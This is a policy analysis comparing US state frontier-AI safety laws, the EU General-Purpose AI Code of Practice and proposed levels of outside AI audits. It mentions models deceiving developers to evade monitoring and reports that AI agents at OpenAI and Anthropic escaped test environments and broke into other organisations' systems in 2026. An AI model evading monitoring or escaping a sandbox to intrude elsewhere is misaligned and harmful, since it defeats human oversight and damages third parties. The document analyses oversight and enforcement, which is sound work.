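New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. That version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, repealed the original article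 and replaced it with a text closely aligned with California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendment March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
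| Who bears the heaviest duties | Developers with a model trained on over 10^26 operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Same | Same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework; a report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit findings |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
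| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The incident deadlines are less strict than they look because few kinds of incident are reportable. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) or a loss of control over a model is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, which is reportable without injury if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do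 more than $1 billion in damage.

It is unclear how many companies the laws cover. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, used estimates from May 2026 to count three models above the computing threshold, all made by xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too low, because developers often don't publish how much computing they use, and Anthropic, which has no model in the count, described SB 53 as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law firm also points out that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

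### What the laws took over and what they left out

SB 53 overlaps with existing practice. A large developer must write and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the measures it applies when a model reaches a threshold, its use of third parties to assess risk, its protection of model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The law also requires a report on each new model that summarises the risk assessments and their results. Developers were already publishing such summaries in documents called system cards, and a system card that contains the required information satisfies the reporting requirement.

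The laws also added requirements that the frameworks lacked. The clearest example is incident reporting to a state agency, which CSIS did not find consistently in the voluntary texts it compared. California and Illinois also require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. These summaries may be the only official information about an unreleased model.

None of the three statutes fixes a threshold. Developers must describe how they define and assess their own, and a developer could set one so high that no model is likely to reach it. The statutes also do not require a developer to pause training, shut down a model or withhold a release. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the RAISE Act prohibited the release of high-risk models, but legislators removed that provision. The laws therefore require less on this point than the Seoul signatories promised.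 Anthropic acted in line with the Seoul promise in April 2026 when it limited its Mythos model to vetted organisations because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, but no authority could have compelled it to do so.

### How a company's own text becomes enforceable

SB 53 makes up for some of this by imposing a civil penalty, which only the attorney general can seek, on a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same words. The legislatures left each company to write its own rules and gave the state power to enforce them, so they didn't have to decide, for example, how a model should be tested for help with biological weapons.

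Suppose a developer's framework commits it to having an outside laboratory test every new model for biological risks before release, but it skips the test to meet a launch date. In 2024, the developer would have risked bad publicity. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. If the developer had also said it was following its framework, that would be a second violation unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, because the law forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. A promise to pause would be enforceable in the same way if a company chose to make one.

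The developer can still avoid a violation, however. It can drop the outside test from its framework before the launch, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could also have written from the start that it "may consider" outside testing "as appropriate", so that skipping the test would breach nothing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. A company can avoid a deception case by promising nothing. Under SB 53, a covered company can't avoid liability by having no framework, but it still has a reason to promise less in the one it publishes. That reason is weaker because the fine is small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the top category, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google.

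Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the breach. While the Illinois bill was awaiting signature, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear mechanism for checking whether a developer follows its framework. Both states rely heavily on what the company discloses, though California also protects employees who report violations. Illinois, by contrast, will require large developers from 2028 to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result.

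The Illinois audit still takes the company's framework as given. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could keep every promise in its framework, satisfy the auditor and still release something dangerous. Certification under Responsible Care had much the same limitation.

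Publishing a framework could also protect a company from liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill from February of that year, proposed a safe harbour under which a developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A vague framework slightly lowers a company's exposure to fines like those in SB 315, but under this safe harbour it could protect the company from very large claims, unless the law also set minimum requirements for the protocol's contents.

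### What the frameworks commit companies to

Because the statutes enforce whatever companies have written, their effect depends heavily on how good the frameworks are. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave 780 scores, one for each framework on each criterion, and supported each with reasoning and quotations from the text.

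Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The assessment also included a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
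| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most frameworks leave major decisions, such as whether to pause development, to the company's discretion and don't make clear who has the final say. Some companies also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

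The absolute scores deserve some caution. Nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The scoring also involves judgement, and it covers what companies wrote down, which may be more or less than what they do. Many of the commitments are too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company has kept them, a finding that depends less on the choice of benchmark and matters most for the state laws. An attorney general would have the same difficulty, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework under SB 53.

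The peer ceiling suggests that legislators could have required much more without inventing new commitments. Requiring every large developer to match the best commitment any of its peers had already made would have raised the median from 18% to 51%. SB 53 instead requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", a term that hardly covers a practice only one company follows.

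### Whether the frameworks brought about the laws

In finding (l) of SB 53, California's legislators stated that the major developers had already voluntarily made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. They concluded that reporting had to become mandatory. On this account, the law was modeled on the developers' voluntary practice.

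Anthropic made a similar case in its letter of support. It wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as examples. It argued that without a law, developers might face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. This argument is close to the motive of raising rivals' costs that Innes and Sam describe, but a company worried only about safety would have written much the same letter.

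The contrast between Wiener's two bills supports the same conclusion. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a shutdown duty, a release ban, compulsory audits and large fines. About a year later he signed SB 53, which consisted largely of what leading developers were already doing. His stated objection to SB 1047, that it focused on the largest models, doesn't explain the difference, because SB 53 does the same and adds a revenue threshold. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, criticized SB 53 for this, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. SB 53's lighter burden is a better explanation. But a rule that companies already follow also adds little burden, so one pair of bills can't show whether the lighter burden or the prior adoption mattered more.

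Anthropic supported SB 53, but other parts of the industry did not. The same three associations opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, objecting to the exposure of trade secrets, the special whistleblower rules, and fines of $1 million for what might be paperwork errors. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, earlier amendments made "to address opposition concerns" had already removed several provisions, including independent audits starting in 2030, a maximum fine of $10 million and protection for contractors who report wrongdoing. In New York, CSIS reports, a requirement for third-party evaluation met "fierce opposition" and was dropped from the final text.

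OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but by 2026 it supported the Illinois bill, SB 315, as did Anthropic. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois committee that the company still preferred federal leadership, but that aligned laws in the three states could create a "de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI's change of position was smaller than it looks, because SB 315 is far milder than SB 1047 and most of its duties would have cost OpenAI little extra, since California's law already applied to the company. The main new burden was the audit, which TechNet objected to because auditors would have to make subjective judgements "without established national standards". The statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so it relies on professional standards for frontier AI that others have yet to settle.

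Illinois's requirement for an annual outside audit is also the clearest example of a legislature going beyond what companies already do. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero even on internal audit. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the state House, justified the bill by pointing to recent events, including an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos publicly.

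Company practice probably entered American law once, in California, and then spread to other states, so the three similar statutes are not three separate confirmations that voluntary standards lead to binding regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, and they used it as one. The legislative findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeat some of California's almost word for word.

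The California bill had other sources too. Its computing threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and the committee's analysis lists the EU AI Act and the governor's working group as sources. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups shaped the voluntary commitments, the European code and the state bills. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for instance, co-wrote the California working group's report and was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code. If the same people put the same ideas into both the frameworks and the laws, the resemblance doesn't prove that one caused the other.

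California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, when only a handful of frameworks existed and most Seoul signatories had not yet published anything. Legislators evidently wanted a law on frontier AI whether or not companies adopted frameworks. The frameworks later provided the basis for a version that the governor would sign. Voluntary adoption therefore seems to have shaped the law's content more than California's decision to pursue one. It may also have limited what the law requires, since "what leading developers already do" was a convenient compromise.

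### Federal attempts to override the state laws

A federal rule could override all three statutes through pre-emption. The House of Representatives made the first attempt in 2025, when it put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the budget bill. More than 50 New York legislators wrote to the Speaker that May to demand the moratorium's removal, and Congress eventually dropped it.

President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so its effect depends on the task force winning those cases or on states giving way. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. Illinois enacted SB 315 the following summer. At the signing, Governor JB Pritzker complained that Congress and the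 president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework to replace what it called cumbersome state AI laws. The most developed proposal so far is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and keep states from going further during that time, but it would also make much of what they have enacted federal law. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the federal government would also license the outside bodies that audit large developers.

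Congress has not enacted the draft, and California's law remains in force. California and Illinois both allow developers to meet state reporting duties by complying with a designated federal standard, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. These clauses determine only which federal rules a state will accept as a substitute. If Congress expressly overrode the state laws, Illinois would lose its audit requirement whether or not the federal law had one.

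## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

In the European Union, the statute came before company practice, the reverse of the order in California. The AI Act became law in 2024 and left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a voluntary code still to be written. By the summer of 2025, when companies could sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, they could no longer influence whether the law passed and were choosing only how to comply with it.

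### The duties behind the code

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. Each company must document its model, including the tests it ran and their results, and give information to businesses that build products on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026.

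"Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause, for example to public health or security. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

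For these models, Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds the duties that matter most for evaluation standards. Developers must evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The law required developers to use standardised protocols before anyone had written them.

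### What a signature is worth in law

A developer can show that it meets these duties in three ways. The first is to follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. This creates a presumption of conformity, so the Commission must treat the developer as compliant on the points the standard covers unless the Commission can show otherwise. The second is to follow a code, which has a weaker effect. Under Article 55, a developer "may rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A developer that uses neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

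Suppose a developer tests a model for cyber risk and an official later decides that the tests were too short. If the developer had fully followed a harmonised standard, the official would have to rebut the presumption that it complied. If it had followed the code, it would have an accepted way to argue its case, but it would still have to convince the official that its tests fulfilled the commitment. If it had used its own method, it would first have to explain why that method was suitable.

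The strongest of these protections has not been available for frontier models. Christoph's *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (2026) reported that the European standards bodies were working mainly on standards for "high-risk" systems, a separate category in the Act that includes software for hiring or credit decisions. He regards the code as a temporary measure until harmonised standards exist.

On the code's official page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. For the first year, until August 2026, signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment would also be treated as acting in good faith by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

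### How the code came about

The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code. Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and more than a thousand companies, academics and campaign groups contributed. The experts published three drafts and missed the deadline by ten weeks. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the final text came out on 10 July 2025. This was three weeks before the duties took effect.

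Companies had a reason to accept a negotiated code, because Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules binding all of them if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. This resembles the threat in Segerson and Miceli's model, except that the Commission's rules would only have filled in the details of a law already in force.

Article 56 originally also let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*. The Act did not define the phrase, which might have allowed the Commission to extend a code beyond its signatories. The Commission never used this power for the general-purpose code, and a 2026 amendment removed it from the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, eliminating one possible way of making the voluntary code binding.

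### The evaluation commitments

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It builds on the safety frameworks companies were already publishing and makes them more demanding. A signatory must write a framework, give it to the AI Office and keep it up to date. For each new model, it must also submit a report with its evaluation results and its reasons for considering the model safe enough to release.

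Like the American state laws, the code leaves each company to define its own risk levels. But signatories also commit to develop, release or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise that the state laws left out, except that the AI Office receives the reasoning behind each decision.

Every signatory must assess the same four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The evaluations must meet scientific criteria that Paskov and colleagues had proposed during the drafting. One is internal validity, which means that a result reflects the model and not a quirk of the test. Paskov and colleagues cite evidence that rewording a benchmark's questions can substantially change a model's score.

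Another criterion is external validity, meaning that the result holds outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3, which anyone could download. Meta tested whether the model would comply with requests for harmful content, but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards with a little further training. The tests therefore gave little indication of how dangerous a modified version would be.

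#### Outside evaluators

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model in addition to its own staff, with two exceptions. It can skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process. It can also proceed without outside evaluators if it looked for them early and found none who were qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search.

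Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin, so the second exception could matter a good deal. A company that searched half-heartedly would benefit from the shortage, so the AI Office would have to judge whether the company had really tried to find an evaluator.

Evaluators also need enough access to find what they are looking for. The code calls for "appropriate" access to the model, to information about it and to time for testing, but does not specify what that means for a particular model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

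| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts and read the answers | Minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | See some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Substantial information | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine its internal workings in full and retrain it | Comprehensive information | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

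Under the code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these terms to their three levels in that order, but the AI Office does not have to accept this interpretation. If it is right, a signatory could meet the lowest level by giving evaluators little more access than customers get. Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If "best practice" means what leading companies currently do, those companies partly set the standard by which the AI Office will judge them.

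Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with deeper access could leak trade secrets or information about how to defeat a model's safeguards, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They think companies can manage most of these problems with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site document rooms.

#### Reports and incidents

The code leaves other gaps. Christoph warned that if the AI Office accepted free-form reports, regulators elsewhere would each design their own template and developers would have to prepare several versions of the same evidence. He asked for a common summary that states which model version the evaluators tested, what access they had and which statistical methods they used.

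He also found that the criteria for a serious incident were only partly specified. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers but did little damage, the incident might not qualify. The code goes further by asking signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

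### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed the whole code. Google signed, but its Kent Walker wrote that the company remained concerned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe, and objected to requirements that might expose trade secrets. A few weeks earlier, Mistral had joined dozens of large European businesses in asking the EU to delay the Act.

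#### Meta

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote on 18 July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He said that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He cited the businesses that had asked for a delay and argued that such rules would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and hold back European companies that wanted to build on them.

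Kaplan did not name the measures he had in mind, but his argument has some support in the text. Article 55 requires evaluations without mentioning outside evaluators, and it does not require a safety framework or a report on each model. His complaint about uncertainty also has a basis, since the code does not specify what counts as "appropriate" access. He did not raise a further difficulty for Meta, which was then releasing its main models for anyone to download. A developer can hardly monitor or withdraw a model running on other people's computers.

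Both of his points have good replies. A code that went no further than Article 55 would not have told companies how to comply with that article, and a company that dislikes one of the code's measures can propose another. Refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, because Meta still has to meet the Act's duties, using methods that the Commission has not approved in advance.

#### xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which gives it the same standing on safety as OpenAI or Google. It said on 31 July 2025 that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. The European Commission says xAI must therefore use "alternative adequate means" to show that it meets its transparency and copyright obligations.

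xAI's position is easier to assess than Meta's because it separates the subjects. The company accepted the commitments on dangerous capabilities and outside testing, which are the most demanding part of the code for a frontier developer. Its quarrel was mostly with rules on disclosure and on the use of copyrighted work, where the interests of publishers and artists conflict directly with those of AI developers.

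#### What the Commission said would follow

In guidelines published the day Meta refused to sign, the Commission said that companies outside the code would have to explain how they complied, for instance by analysing the gaps between their own measures and the code's. They might also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about what they were doing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

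The gap analysis gives the code some influence over companies that rejected it. Meta, for example, can use a different method to evaluate a model, but the AI Office will probably ask how that method compares with the one in the code.

The European Commission's list of signatories shrank from 28 companies, plus xAI, in April 2026 to 21, plus xAI, by September. Eight companies were no longer listed, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one had been added. The Commission gave no reason for the changes. None of the eight is a frontier developer, and all the large American companies that signed in 2025 remained. Meta was still not on the list, nor were leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

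### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). That delay has little effect at the frontier, because developers replace their leading models well within two years.

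The Commission can now demand information and fine a company that withholds it or gives misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. The code's vague wording on access does not limit these evaluations, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot watch how they test the model. When the Commission hires outside experts for an evaluation, it has to consider whether they had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months.

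In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there appears to be a breach and a risk of serious damage. Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, it can also impose fines for intentional or negligent breaches of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, whereas the maximum penalty for a single violation of California's law is $1 million.

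The AI Office has limited staff for this work. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, 40 staff members worked on AI safety in the months before enforcement began. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

#### The first requests

The Commission began by requesting information from companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, after hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

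The Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether it questioned non-signatories more closely, as its guidelines had suggested it might. There were more recipients than signatories, so some recipients must not have signed the code. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave a reason other than signing for leaving some developers out, which was that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Signing can start such a dialogue, since signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, but a company can also talk to officials without signing.

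#### The reported cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the whole code. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, all subjects on which signatories had made commitments.

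Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). There is no finding against either company, but the first developers reported to be facing formal proceedings are signatories to the Code, and the report does not mention Meta.

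Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complied with the AI Act, but this helps only if the company followed the code. An investigator can compare a signatory's written commitments with what the company did, and has a reason to close the case if the company kept them. The Commission never offered immunity for serious incidents. At that stage, a signature might at most reduce the fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount.

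The companies may have a better defence in Article 2(8) of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Constantin cites lawyers who think the exclusion puts such testing outside the Act's scope.

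The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exclusion also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally describes a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, so it fits an agent's accidental escape poorly. The outcome may depend on whether the models involved were already on sale, since the exclusion covers only the period before release. Timing could also matter, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

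If the lawyers are right, the gap also affects the code. Signatories promise to assess risks throughout development, but the Commission could not fine them for breaking that promise where the Act doesn't apply. The code would then be little stronger than the Seoul pledge for testing before release.

### Whether the law or reputation made companies sign

In Segerson and Miceli's inequality, a company weighs the cost of acting voluntarily against the chance of a mandate. Under the Act, the mandate already exists, so the company compares two ways of complying with it. Suppose following the code would cost a developer 10. Using its own methods would cost 7, and defending them to the AI Office would cost another 5, for a total of 12, so it signs. A developer that expected to defend its methods for 2 would pay only 9, so it would refuse. Without the Act, both could do nothing, and their only loss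 would be any damage to their reputations from refusing.

Most of the evidence suggests that frontier developers signed the code because of the law. Google signed despite openly criticising the code, which makes sense if it would otherwise have had to prove compliance some other way. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the copyright chapter, as a company would if it were weighing the burden of compliance subject by subject. Its choice is also consistent with concern for its reputation, since refusing the safety chapter would have looked worse than refusing the one on copyright.

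Meta signed the White House commitments in 2023 and the Seoul commitments in 2024, when a signature brought good publicity and no regulator could enforce the promises. It refused to sign the code, which covered some of the same subjects but was backed by a regulator. Concern for its reputation was apparently no longer enough to make Meta sign once signing had legal consequences. The law behind the code gave companies a stronger reason to comply in some way, but it also gave Meta a reason to be careful about what it signed.

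Reputation was probably a stronger motive for the small companies. Many of them do not build models with systemic risk, so they had little to gain from the Safety and Security chapter except being listed beside Google and Microsoft. Eight names disappeared from the list around the time enforcement began, which would fit this explanation. It would fit equally well if the Commission had removed companies that offered no general-purpose model.

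DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the code, although the Act applies to them if they offer their models in the EU. This suggests a limit to the law's influence. A legal duty gives a company a reason to sign only if the company expects the duty to be enforced, and before August 2026 there was no record of enforcement. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could provide one. Other developers will have a reason to sign if the Commission gives the two companies visible credit for having done so, but if it treats them exactly as it would treat Meta, which did not sign, the main remaining benefit of signing will be less paperwork.

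## Standards for outside audits and evaluations

Illinois's audit requirement, which starts in 2028, relies on professional standards that auditors have not yet agreed on for frontier AI. The outside auditors promised for the end of 2026 under the second White House pledge will need a definition of their job even sooner. Since August 2025, evaluators, developers and governments have published texts that could help define it. If auditors agree on one of these voluntary texts as their standard, it could gain legal force in Illinois without another vote in the legislature.

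### Four levels of assurance

The fullest proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from universities, testing organisations and an AI insurance company, but none from a frontier developer. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, not a better rating for the company, so a high-level audit could firmly establish that a developer's safeguards are poor.

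| Level | What the auditor sees | What the audit can uncover | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | One system for a few weeks, through the interface that customers' software uses, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
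| AAL-2 (moderate) | One or more systems for months, with some of their internal workings; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models in full, over several years; any decision or process | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
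| AAL-4 (very high) | Everything, continuously, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits mainly catch mistakes. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the company says in writing. At AAL-2, the auditor re-runs some of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Finding out whether a company is lying requires AAL-3, where the auditor can track the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues model it on arms control and suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement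 on AI safety.

In January 2026 they described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. Most outside evaluators fell short of it because they had only the same access as ordinary users. One of the few AAL-1 audits they identified took place in 2025, when METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, though both might be ready during 2027 if developers and funders invested heavily. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

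The case for going beyond AAL-1 is that an audit can be right about one system and still mislead people about the company. A developer may keep its public chatbot under tight control while giving a large customer a version with fewer restrictions. It may also guard its model weights badly, so a thief could steal them and run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

### One model, two reports

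Suppose a developer says that its new model cannot break into a well-defended company network on its own. It also says that filters stop customers from using the model to try, and that its safety committee approved the release in advance. In fact, the model succeeds in about one attempt in ten.

In a hypothetical AAL-1 audit, the auditors have three weeks to test whether a model can reliably carry out an attack. They switch off the filters and have the model attempt the attack five times with a standard set of tools. It fails each time, but a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all five attempts 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The auditors also read the company's policies and speak to a few managers, who confirm that the committee approved the release. They accurately report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably carry out the attack.

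AAL-2 auditors have four months and run 60 attempts, six of which succeed. If each attempt costs $150, an attacker would pay about $1,500 per success. The auditors also find in the company's records that the committee approved the release two days after the launch, and that one business customer has a version without filters.

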